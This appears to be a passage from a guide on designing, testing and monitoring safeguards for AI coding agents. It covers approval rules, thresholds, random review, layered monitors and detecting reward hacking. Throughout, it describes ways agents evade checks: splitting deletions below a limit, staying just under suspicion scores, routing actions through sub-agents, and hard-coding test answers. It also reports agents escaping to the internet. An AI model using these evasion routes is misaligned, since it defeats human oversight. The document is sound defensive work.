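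Blocking also helps only if stopping is safe. An agent that stops halfway through reorganizing a database may leave it unusable, and a pilot can't pause an aircraft while its sensors recover. For some actions, a designer can instead let the agent act but hold the result. *Kairos* (2026) proposes keeping an agent's changes in a staging area until a monitor has validated them. This gives the monitor more time and information than it had when the agent proposed the action. If the monitor rejects a change, it must notify the agent, which might otherwise continue as if the change had gone through.

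The company does the same with large database changes. The agent makes them on a copy, and the copy goes live only after approval.

### Overlap protections at handovers

Gaps often open when one safeguard stops before the next one starts, as happens between the overnight and daytime price bands on US stocks. When one safeguard takes over from another, the second should start before the first stops, and the stricter rule should apply while both are active.

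Agents create another kind of handover when they delegate work. To a monitor watching a sub-agent, the main agent's instructions look like a user's request, so even a task the user never wanted appears authorized. Anthropic therefore runs its classifier when the main agent assigns the task, while it is still clear who chose the task. The classifier runs again when the results come back, in case the sub-agent was hijacked by something it read. This second check only adds a warning to the results, so it depends on the main agent to heed it.

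For the coding agent, an on-call approver starts at 4:45 p.m., 15 minutes before the day shift ends. An approval applies only to the exact command the approver saw and expires after 15 minutes, so the agent can't get approval at 4:59 and run something different overnight. Overlapping the shifts takes extra staff time and can fail if each approver assumes the other is handling a request.

### Soften the thresholds

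A fixed threshold lets an optimizer avoid a safeguard by staying just below it. For example, if a company requires approval for deleting 100 or more records, an agent can delete 99 at a time without review.

A gradual limit makes splitting less useful to the agent. Suppose a deletion of n records has an n% chance of review by a person, up to a maximum of 100%. Deleting 100 records at once then always leads to a review. If the agent instead makes ten deletions of ten records, the chance of at least one review is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. With 100 single deletions, it is about 63%. Splitting still helps the agent, but much less than under the fixed threshold, where it reduced the chance from 100% to zero. Counting all recent deletions together would reduce the advantage further.

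The drawback is more review of harmless work. An agent that deletes five records 20 times a day would trigger one review a day on average.

Some safeguards switch on when a measurement gets too high. For example, extra monitoring might start when an agent's suspicion score reaches 70. If the monitoring stops as soon as the score falls below 70, the agent can drop to 69 and act unobserved. Setting a lower threshold for switching off, such as 40, prevents this. But the monitoring then runs for longer, and an agent that never reaches 70 can still avoid it.

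### Make checks unpredictable

If people can't review everything, they should randomly choose which cases to review. An optimizer can't move to the unchecked cases if nobody has decided yet which cases those will be. Random errors in a monitor are harder to exploit than patterned ones for the same reason.

The company's reviewers read a random 5% of the commands that the automatic check has allowed on the test system. They have a 5% chance of seeing a violation that occurs once, but a 92% chance of seeing at least one of 50 violations. Random review therefore works better for small, recurring harms than for a single disastrous command.

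Random review fails if the agent can predict which commands will be selected. It can do this if the company reviews every twentieth command or draws the sample on a machine the agent controls. The company should choose the sample on a separate machine after the commands have run.

### Require a substitute for anything switched off

Engineers sometimes have a good reason to switch off a safeguard, as when AI developers measure a model's capabilities. The switch should work only if a compensating control is already running.

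Claude Code's mode for skipping permissions removed every approval request, and Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions started in it. Auto mode also spares users the interruptions, but it replaces the requests with a classifier.

To compare human approval with the classifier, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions and replaced one approval request in each with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89%. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, and Anthropic sells the product it was testing. An earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves.

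In the example, an engineer can switch off human approval for up to an hour during an emergency. The switch works only after the system has made a fresh backup and confirmed that a monitor able to stop the agent is running. If the agent's credentials also give it access to the backup, one mistake could destroy both the data and the backup.

### The coding agent after the changes

| Situation | What happens before the command runs |
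|---|---|
| Production, office hours, long command | Automatic check, and a person approves changes to data |
| Production, office hours, short command | The same |
| Production, nights and weekends | Automatic check, and changes to data wait for the on-call approver |
| Test system, any time | Automatic check, and people later read a random 5% |
| Nobody answers the approval request | The command waits |
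| The agent passes the work to a sub-agent | Checks at both ends of the handover and on every command |
| An engineer has switched approval off | Automatic check, with a fresh backup and a live monitor, for at most an hour |

The new design needn't overwhelm the approvers. If the agent runs 2,000 commands a week, the old rule, which selected commands by length, would send about 29 to the approvers. The new rule selects commands that change data in production. Of the 2,000 commands, 600 go to production, and if a tenth of those change data, the approvers will review 60, about twice as many as before.

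The automatic check will still make mistakes, and it won't cover actions that bypass the command program, such as sending email through a direct connection. The company would have to find these routes and add the same check to each.

### Layers need different gaps

Two layers that each miss 10% of attacks miss only 1% together if their errors are independent, since 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If both miss the same attacks, they still miss 10%, and the second layer adds nothing. Most pairs fall somewhere in between. For miss rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation φ between the misses, the combined rate is:

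p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

When both layers miss 10%, this equals 0.01 + 0.09φ. A correlation of 0.4 therefore raises the combined rate from 1% to 4.6%.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured the overlap between layers on 560 agent actions that a safeguard should have blocked. The layers were a set of 174 text-matching rules and several language models acting as judges.

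| Pair | Missed by each | Expected if independent | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language-model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and a language-model judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The judges tended to miss the same actions, and choosing judges from different companies did not clearly help. The rules were less accurate than the judge in the table, but adding them to that judge helped more than adding a second judge. A layer's own accuracy was a poor guide to how much it added to the other layers. For example, an extra pack of rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's misses by a fifth but caught nothing that a group of three judges had missed.

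Combining safeguards that make different mistakes is not enough if they make too many. The rules missed 53% of actions from a field they did not target, so they would let through about half of whatever an independent partner missed. Yang's test also had no attacker who adapted to the safeguards, and someone who can read the rules can write a command that none of them matches.

In Anthropic's experiment with human testers, the classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers caught six of those, but would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's. Requiring both to approve each command would therefore have reduced the miss rate only from 11.0% to 10.4%.

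The same problem affects methods for making AI systems safe. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten methods that each fail 10% of the time. All ten would fail together in one case in ten billion if their failures were independent, but in one case in ten if their failures were perfectly correlated. Dung and Mai compare seven real methods with seven conditions that could make them fail, and tentatively conclude that many share weaknesses. Their analysis is theoretical and does not measure failure rates. They argue that researchers should often prefer a method that fails in different conditions from the others, even if it fails more often.

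For the coding agent, this favours an automatic check that combines fixed rules with one language model over a check that uses two. It also favours protecting the backup with credentials that neither the agent nor the monitor has.

### Safeguards that look redundant

Overlapping layers are easy to lose because each one seems unnecessary while the others work. *Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) examines how this happens in agents that improve themselves by rewriting the prompts and rules around a fixed model. An acceptance test keeps the new version if it performs better on a batch of tasks.

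In So and colleagues' main setting, an agent used simulated apps, and its notes sometimes contained another user's password. They measured the harm under all 16 combinations of four written safeguards: a statement of whose password each note held, and instructions to use a noted password only if it matched the requester's own, to check the account after logging in, and never to act for anyone else. With the DeepSeek model that ran the agent, either of the first two safeguards alone kept misuse at or below 5%.

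They ran 411 improvement loops under ten acceptance rules, some in a second setting where an agent cleaned up old data. In 393 of the loops, they proposed deleting one randomly chosen safeguard at each step and recorded whether the acceptance test allowed it. They then gave some of the final versions to a weaker model, Qwen3-30B, as an operator might to save money.

| The test accepts a new version if | Loops that ended unprotected | Password misuse with the weaker model |
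|---|---|---|
| It solves more tasks | 5 of 6 | 48% |
| It solves more tasks and 120 extra runs show no new harm | 0 of 6 | 21% |
| It solves more tasks and stays safe without any one of its safeguards | 0 of 6 | 4% |
| Its improvement is statistically significant | 0 of 6 | 0.4% |

Testing for harm kept the agent safe with its original model but did not preserve the spare safeguards. In one loop, three deletions in a row passed a test that checked every harmful task in its batch. The final version misused passwords in 2.5% of runs with the original model and 57.5% with the weaker one, which relied mainly on the labels that showed who owned each password.

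Requiring a significant improvement worked well here because deleting a safeguard barely affected performance, so few deletions passed. It worked badly when a safeguard slowed the agent down. In the clean-up setting, one safeguard reduced task success by 15 percentage points. All six loops stayed protected with 20 tasks per test, but all six lost their protection with 40, because the larger test was better at detecting the real gain from deleting the safeguard.

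So and colleagues tried two remedies. The simpler one stops the agent from editing the safety text. Four loops that did this kept every safeguard, and misuse with the weaker model was 1.9%. But the designer has to know which text matters for safety. GEPA, an existing tool for improving prompts, left the password rules intact in all three of its runs. In two of them, it rewrote other text into an instruction to log in with the stored passwords, and the weaker model then sometimes misused those passwords.

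The other remedy is to test each new version by removing each remaining safeguard in turn, and to accept the version only if it stays safe every time. This protected every loop, but where the safeguards slowed the agent down, keeping them reduced task success by 35 percentage points. The test also detects missing safeguards better than weakened ones. In all three loops where a model could rewrite the text freely, it accepted a weaker version of one safeguard.

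These experiments show how erosion can happen but don't measure how often it does. Most of the loops tested deletions the researchers had planted, and the weaker Qwen models solved only about 5% of the ordinary tasks. With two stronger models, the version that did badly under Qwen3-30B misused passwords in at most 5% of runs.

The company should still keep its approval rules out of files the agent can edit, and retest the rules whenever it changes the model. A manager can repeat the error in the acceptance tests by cutting a control because it hasn't caught anything for a year. That control may be the only one that would work after the next change.

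### Safeguards that block useful work

Checking everything can stop an agent from doing its job. One defence that Joos and Pradel compared with AgentBouncer let through about as few attacks as AgentBouncer did, but the agent completed only about 1% of its tasks under it. In *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane (2026) found that a strict check blocked all 50 attacks in a synthetic test but also rejected 16 of 50 harmless tasks.

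Asking a person about everything causes a different problem, because people can become less careful as requests accumulate. In Anthropic's experiment, testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Outside the experiment, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, but they rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval. The difference suggests that people pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones, although plans may just need more correction than commands.

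These are good arguments against crude checks and universal human approval, but weaker ones against a precise automatic check on every action. AgentBouncer did not reduce the agent's success at ordinary tasks, and Ameur and colleagues' more precise check blocked the same 50 attacks as the strict one.

Reducing false alarms can weaken protection. The fast first stage of Anthropic's classifier wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the 52 real dangerous ones. Adding a slower second stage, which rechecks the actions the first one flags, reduced false alarms to 0.4% but raised the share of missed dangerous actions to 17%. With both stages, an agent that takes 200 ordinary actions faces 0.8 false alarms on average. Each usually leads to one retry, because the agent learns why the classifier blocked the action and looks for another way. Whether having fewer false alarms justifies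 the extra misses depends on what the agent can damage.

### When to leave a gap open

Some gaps cost more to close than the damage they allow. If a gap lets through r harmful actions a year, and each does an average of D in damage, closing it for c a year saves money only if rD is greater than c. Suppose the agent breaks the test system twice a year and each repair costs $500. Paying someone $20,000 a year to approve test commands would cost far more than the $1,000 a year in repairs it could prevent.

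Estimating r is the hard part. A clean record is weak evidence that the gap won't be used, as the hide-and-seek experiment showed, so the designer should estimate how often optimizers would use the gap if they all knew about it. An average is misleading when a single failure would be irreparable or the damage would fall on outsiders who never accepted the risk.

Claude Code's auto mode has a deliberate gap. The classifier doesn't check each edit the agent makes to files inside the user's project, because version control keeps earlier copies that the user can restore. That is reasonable if the agent can't erase those copies without a check. The agent could also write a harmful program into a file, but running it would require a shell command, which the classifier does check.

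Leaving a gap open is easiest to justify when the harm would be small and someone would notice it in time to undo it. The decision should be recorded with the name of the person responsible and an expiry date, like any other exception, so that someone has to reconsider it as models improve. AISI reconsidered its test agents' internet access too late.

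## Testing for gaps and detecting their use

The redesigned coding agent still needs testing, because its designers may have overlooked a condition, and a later change to a setting or a model can open a new gap. Tests before release can find gaps, and records of live use can show whether anyone is exploiting them.

### Both sides of each boundary

Testers should start by listing every condition that can change what the safeguard does. The written rule usually contains only some of them. Reading the code and settings will reveal others, as will asking staff what they switch off and when. Testers should also remove each input the safeguard needs, such as the clock or the approval service, and see what happens.

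The next tests fall just inside and just outside each boundary. To test a rule that requires approval for deleting 100 or more records, a tester would try deleting 99, 100 and 101. If 100 goes through without approval, the safeguard has malfunctioned, perhaps because a programmer wrote "more than 100". If 99 goes through, the software is following the rule, but the rule has a gap if losing 99 records would do harm. Each test therefore needs to record both whether the safeguard acted and whether the action could have done damage.

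Several of the coding agent's safeguards depend on the time. A tester would use one 15-minute approval after 14 minutes and another after 16, and check what happens to a command that is still running when an engineer's hour without approval ends. Requests at 4:44, 4:46, 4:59 and 5:01 p.m. would test the handover between approvers. These tests are worth repeating when the clocks change, in case the server and office clocks differ.

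### Combinations of conditions

Some gaps appear only when several conditions coincide. Here are five conditions for the coding agent, with four values each.

| Condition | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Office hours | Handover | Weeknight | Weekend |
| Target | Test system | Production | Production, through the test system | Backup |
| Sender | Main agent | Sub-agent | Script the agent wrote | Scheduled job |
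| Action | Read | Change one record | Delete records | Change permissions |
| Approver | Approves | Refuses | Doesn't answer | Approval switched off |

There are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, too many if a person has to play the approver each time. Pairwise testing uses a smaller set in which every value of one condition appears with every value of each other condition. Any two conditions here have 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, so the set needs at least 16 tests. These 16 are enough:

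11111, 12234, 13342, 14423, 21222, 22143, 23431, 24314, 31333, 32412, 33124, 34241, 41444, 42321, 43213, 44132

Each digit gives the value of one condition, in the order of the table. In test 33124, the main agent changes one record on a weeknight, reaching production through the test system while approval is off.

But none of these tests checks whether a deletion in production waits when nobody answers, which was one of the main reasons for the redesign. Only test 31333 combines a deletion with a silent approver, and it runs on the test system, where the agent doesn't need approval. The tests cover that pair of conditions, but the gap also depends on a third, that the deletion is in production. The 16 tests include only 160 of the 640 possible combinations of three values, so they have a 75% chance of missing a gap that depends on three particular values.

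| To cover every | Combinations to cover | Fewest tests |
|---|---|---|
| Pair of values | 160 | 16 |
| Group of three | 640 | 64 |
| Group of four | 1,280 | 256 |
| Group of five | 1,024 | 1,024 |

How many conditions to test together depends on how many a typical failure involves. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US standards agency NIST, reports that one or two factors cause most software failures and that nearly all involve six or fewer. In one web server, Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) found that a single value, such as an overlong file name, caused about 40% of failures and that two values together caused another 30%. Pairwise testing could have missed the remaining 30%. According to NIST, several studies found that tests covering every combination of four to six values detected all the faults that exhaustive testing did.

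These figures come from bugs that nobody was trying to trigger, but nothing steers an optimizer toward simple combinations. *RACC* (2026), which proposes ways to measure the coverage of language-model safety tests, notes that complex attacks often exploit uncommon combinations. Even testing every combination in the table would miss a gap that depends on a condition the table omits, such as a direct connection that bypasses the command program.

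In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) measured how much different tests miss by running every combination of image and text damage. They gave four models 1,500 questions about images, and damaged the image and the wording in five ways each, such as blur or typing errors, at four strengths. This made 40 single changes and 400 combinations per question. Of the questions the two Qwen models passed under all 40 single changes, they failed 26% to 29% under at least one combination. Fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests on those questions failed, so an average score would have hidden the problem.

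Testing the extremes helped but missed some failures. Of the questions that also survived the 25 combinations of the strongest damage, 11% to 14% failed under a milder combination. With 25 tests per question, pairwise sets found 53% to 57% of the affected questions, while starting with the strongest damage found 65% to 68%. Ordering the tests by which combinations had broken the other models found about 80%. These failures were wrong answers by small models rather than breaches of a safeguard, so the percentages may not apply to safeguards. But in these tests, covering every pair was less effective than starting where failures tended to occur.

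### Tests that adapt

A fixed test set loses value as designers and optimizers learn from it. In *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*, by Tam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), AI research agents attempted the same task 50 or 100 times and received a score after each attempt. With fixed inputs, an agent could learn to produce the expected outputs without doing the calculation. On tasks that required fast code, the researchers generated random inputs and invalidated programs that broke rules against reward hacking, for example by reusing the reference answers.

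Adaptive testing puts an optimizer on the tester's side. Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *STELLAR*, describe one version, developed at BMW and the Technical University of Munich. It describes each input by features such as topic, politeness, slang and spelling mistakes, and then works in a loop:

1. Generate 20 inputs with random features and send them to the system.
2. Score each response by how close it comes to a failure.
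3. Keep the inputs with the worst responses, swap features between them and change a few at random.
4. Generate new inputs from these features and repeat until the time runs out.

This adaptive search found 2.5 times as many failures on average as existing methods, including random and combinatorial testing, but it did not always find a wider variety of them. On Mistral 7B, a weak model, random tests reached 92% of the groups the researchers sorted failures into, compared with 82% for the adaptive search. On the harder GPT-5-Chat, the adaptive search was slightly ahead, with 98% against 96%. It therefore makes sense to use random or combinatorial tests for breadth and an adaptive search to pursue the weaknesses they reveal.

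The search can also exploit errors in its scorer. Sorokin and colleagues used a language model to judge the responses, and it made a fair number of mistakes when they checked it against labelled examples. A search for low scores will tend to collect responses that the judge wrongly marks as unsafe, so people should read a sample before counting them.

An adaptive tester of the coding agent starts with a goal, such as deleting a customer's record without approval. If the check blocks the obvious command, the tester tries the deletion through a sub-agent, then from a script, then through the test system. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend fixing the number of attempts in advance. Otherwise testers may stop early when results look good, and nobody can compare two systems fairly.

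### Defences that fit their tests

Designers who repeatedly repair a safeguard against the same cases can end up with one that works only on those cases. In *EvoSafeHarness*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write the software that controls an AI agent's actions. Each version was scored by the percentage of ordinary tasks the agent completed minus the percentage of attacks that succeeded. The language model then studied the failures and revised the software.

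A second review, also by a language model, took place before scoring. The reviewer saw the proposed rules but not the test tasks, and looked for easy ways around each rule, such as renaming a file or rephrasing an instruction. To find out whether this review mattered, the researchers repeated three of the searches without it and tested the winners on 100 new tasks each.

| Area | Search tasks, with review | Search tasks, no review | New tasks, with review | New tasks, no review |
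|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 65 | 65 | 69.0 | 50.5 |
| Telecoms | 85 | 95 | 85.2 | 76.2 |
| File system | 35 | 45 | 81.4 | 50.5 |

The unreviewed defences did as well or better on the tasks used to build them, but scored 19.5 points lower on average on new tasks. One unreviewed telecoms rule protected personal data only when the agent used either of two tools named in the rule. The search had in effect added a trigger condition that matched the tests, so an equally capable tool with another name would have bypassed the rule.

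Reliance on names does not explain all of the differences. In finance, an audit found no rules that depended on names in either defence, yet the unreviewed one still scored 18.6 points lower. Chance may account for part of the differences, since there was only one search of each kind per area. A score alone can't solve the problem, as the file-system search shows. The designing model identified that its leading candidate depended on file names and wrote two versions that didn't, but the selection rule broke a tie in favour of the fragile original.

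Li and colleagues then froze a defence built with review and let an attacker revise each attack up to 16 times. On this separate benchmark, the share of tasks on which an attack succeeded rose from 10.7% to 17.9%. A tester who stopped after two revisions would have seen no increase. The percentages match three and five successes in 28 tasks, so the sample may have been small.

The practical rule is to keep some test cases hidden from everyone who works on the safeguard, including any model that helps write it. Once the designers have seen the results on those cases and changed something in response, they need new ones.

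### What a clean result proves

Suppose a safeguard has a failure rate of p. The chance that n independent random tests produce no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that remains reasonably consistent with a clean result:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If 300 tests produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 1%. With no failures in 3,000 tests, that limit falls to about 0.1%. Medical researchers use the same calculation when a trial records no cases of a side effect.

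A low failure rate can still mean many failures, because the expected number is the rate multiplied by the number of uses (*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, 2026). The coding agent runs 2,000 commands a week, so after 3,000 clean tests it could still have two failures a week. To lower that bound to one failure a year, the company would need about 312,000 clean tests.

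Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this reasoning to AI safety tests. A clean result on AdvBench, a benchmark of 520 harmful prompts, rules out a harm rate of 1% with 95% confidence. But it hardly distinguishes a rate of one in 1,000 from one in 2,000, because a clean result is 77% as likely under the higher rate as under the lower.

Skilled testers can provide much stronger evidence than fixed prompts. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a testing campaign would break an unsafe system 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. A campaign is then nine times as likely to fail to break the system if the system is safe. Equally strong evidence for distinguishing a harm rate of one in 1,000 from one in 2,000 would take about 4,400 fixed prompts. If a campaign would break safe and unsafe systems equally often, its failure gives no evidence about whether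 the system is safe, however high its usual success rate.

The 3/n bound holds only if the tests are independent and the tester notices every failure. Rewordings of the same request are not independent, so 520 rewordings of ten requests are much weaker evidence than 520 different requests. If a grader notices only 80% of failures, 3,000 tests with no observed failures support a bound of 3/(0.8 × 3,000), or 0.125%, instead of 0.1%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises asking how thorough the detection was whenever a study reports no events.

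The bound applies only to the kinds of situation in the sample. If 30 of the 3,000 tests took place during handovers between approvers, the bound for handovers is 3/30, or 10%. Drug-safety specialists calculate separate limits for age groups in the same way, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. An optimizer that has found a gap can send nearly every command through it, even if only one random command in 10,000 would reach it.

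### Crowding just outside a threshold

Logs from live use can reveal what the tests missed, but only if the system also logs actions that don't trigger the safeguard. For example, if deleting 100 or more records requires approval, the system should still log smaller deletions.

Tax economists developed a method for detecting whether people respond to a threshold. When a higher tax rate applies above a certain income, some people have a reason to report slightly less, and returns "bunch" just below that income. To measure the bunching, economists fit a smooth curve to the number of returns at incomes further from the threshold, use it to estimate how many returns would fall near the threshold without the rule, and subtract that estimate from the actual count.

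Suppose the company counts a month's deletions in each size range. Away from the threshold, each range has ten fewer deletions than the one before it.

| Records deleted | Expected deletions | Actual deletions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80–89 | 110 | 110 | 0 |
| 90–99 | 100 | 190 | +90 |
| 100–109 | 90 | 40 | −50 |
| 110–119 | 80 | 80 | 0 |

There are 90 more deletions than expected just below the threshold. Chance would rarely move an expected count of 100 by more than about 20, so something else is causing the excess. Only 50 deletions are missing from just above the threshold, but splitting could account for the other 40, because an agent that breaks a deletion of 297 records into three of 99 adds three deletions to the range just below.

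The same crowding could have a harmless cause unrelated to the rule, such as a popular database tool that deletes records in batches of 95. The company can check the month before the rule began. If that month already had 170 deletions in the 90–99 range, when the curve predicted 100, then 70 of the 90 extra deletions are probably unrelated to the rule, and chance could explain the other 20. The Shenzhen study similarly compared the same stocks before and after their price limit tightened.

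Moving the threshold gives a stronger test. If the company lowers it to 80 and the crowding moves to 70 to 79, people or agents are responding to the rule. This doesn't prove abuse, since an engineer may keep deletions small to avoid waiting for approval, and smaller deletions may be safer. The individual records can help show whether someone split a larger deletion. Three deletions of 99 from the same table within a minute look like one split deletion, but three from unrelated tables over a week do not.

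### Activity that moves and scores that diverge

When a safeguard covers only some hours or modes, exploitation can show up as a shift of activity to the uncovered ones. Suppose a company starts requiring approval for daytime deletions, and the share of deletions that happen at night rises from 30% to 55%. The share of read commands at night, which the rule doesn't affect, also rises from 30% to 50%, because the company has opened an office in Singapore. The new office probably explains 20 points of the 25-point rise in night deletions, leaving 5 that might be evasion.

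Subtracting the change in an unaffected activity works only if the other causes affect both activities equally, and the Singapore staff may delete more than their colleagues. To check, the company could require approval at night too during a few randomly chosen weeks. If deletions move back to the daytime in those weeks, the rule probably caused the shift to nights. Developers can run a similar experiment on a model by giving it the same tasks with and without signs that a monitor is running.

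An agent in training may exploit a gap without ever changing the timing or size of its actions. In that case, the sign to look for is a score that rises while an independent measure of the same ability does not. That measure has to come from outside the training process, because the reward and the monitor's flags can both look good while undetected cheating continues, as happened in the Countdown experiment.

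In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems, rewarding it for passing tests it could see and keeping a separate set of tests hidden. About 85% of the solutions that passed the visible tests cheated, for instance by writing in the expected answers. The published rates imply that roughly 56% of attempts passed the visible tests, but only 5% were honest solutions that also passed the hidden tests.

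A smaller difference may have an innocent cause. Hidden tests can be harder than visible ones, contain errors or be too few. With 200 hidden tests and a pass rate near 50%, chance alone can move the result by about seven percentage points either way. The quickest way to check for cheating is to read some solutions that passed the visible tests and failed the hidden ones. Those that cheat will contain the expected answers or changes to the tests, while honest mistakes will look like attempts at a general solution.

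### Flagging attempts that fail

Monitors often learn from known cases of successful cheating, and Jiang and colleagues show that this can leave out failed attempts. They labelled 173,561 coding sessions in two ways. The first label marked any attempted shortcut, such as deleting a test or hard-coding its answer. The second marked a shortcut only if the solution passed the visible tests and failed the hidden ones. An agent that deleted one test but still failed another therefore received only the first label.

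On problems where the agent could edit the tests, the test sample contained 2,478 attempts to cheat but only 333 successes. Monitors trained on successes detected other successes well, but their AUC for detecting attempts was between 0.133 and 0.650, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Most of them rated attempts as less suspicious than honest work, probably because their training data labelled so many failed attempts as innocent. The same kinds of monitor trained on attempts scored 0.962 to 0.998. The difference was much smaller where the agent could not edit the tests.

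Failed attempts are also an early warning. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, there is a 95% chance that at least one failure comes before the first success. At OpenAI, an agent tried and failed to reach the internet through Artifactory less than three weeks before other agents succeeded.

Jiang and colleagues also used their monitor to set a penalty during training. A solution that passed the visible tests earned a reward of 1, and the most suspicious solutions had the full penalty deducted. With a penalty of 0.5, a detected cheat still earned more than an honest failure, and about 81% of passing solutions cheated in one set of runs. With a penalty of 10, that share fell to between 1% and 5%. The size of the penalty mattered here because the monitor detected nearly all the shortcuts, unlike the monitor in the Countdown experiment.

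A simpler monitor looked only at which words appeared in the code. Its AUC on the model's passing solutions fell from 0.96 to 0.14 during training, as the model learned to write cheats with few comments. Developers therefore have to recheck a monitor on new output while training continues.

The results are limited because the prompts told the model that it could cheat, and one told it to make the tests pass "by any means necessary". With a neutral prompt, it took shortcuts in only 0.9% of 4,000 sessions. The monitors also transferred unevenly to a different set of coding problems, where one version had an AUC of 0.917 and another 0.634. Flagging attempts also creates more work for reviewers, and some flagged attempts will be honest mistakes. A company can record every attempt and alert a person only when attempts repeat, get closer to succeeding or threaten serious harm.

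### After finding a gap

Suppose the logs show that the coding agent has been deleting 99 records at a time to avoid approval. The company should first contain the problem, even if it doesn't yet fully understand it. It can require approval for every deletion, or stop the agent if nobody knows what else it has done. Staff should save the logs before changing anything, search them for earlier uses of the gap and tell anyone whose data the agent deleted.

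They should then search nearby conditions, because there may be other gaps. They can vary the number of records, the table, the sender and the hour, first one at a time and then together. They should also look for other ways to cause the same harm, such as overwriting records or setting them to expire. Small changes to a test can matter a great deal. In one model Wan and Wang tested, the strongest combinations of damage missed many questions the model could fail. Reducing the damage to the wording by one level exposed more than half of them.

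The repair should cover the whole group of routes if possible. For example, the company could count all recent deletions from a table together, whichever agent made them and however it split them. The searches in *EvoSafeHarness* often replaced narrow rules with broader ones. Early versions separately blocked an upload command, a copy to a hidden folder and an encoded file in a shared directory. Later versions instead had a single ban on moving sensitive data outside the places the task named, which also stopped routes that had not come up in the search. The company should also address whatever made the agent avoid approval, such as approvers who take hours to answer.

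After a repair, testers first rerun the original case and similar ones. They then repeat the boundary and combination tests, along with a set of harmless tasks, because the repair may have broken something else or made the safeguard too strict. The original case belongs in the permanent test set, but passing it is weak evidence about cases the designers have not seen. To test for those, the company needs a new adaptive search and, if it wants to quote a 3/n bound, a new random sample, because the earlier clean results apply to the old version.

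The company should repeat these tests whenever it changes the model, its instructions, its tools, a threshold or the hours of operation. Full testing after every change may be too slow, but the company can use earlier results to decide where to start. In Wan and Wang's experiment, starting with the combinations that had broken other models found about 70% of the affected questions for the Qwen models within ten tests, while starting with the strongest damage found only about 30%. Some random and adaptive tests should follow, because a new model can fail in ways that earlier models did not.
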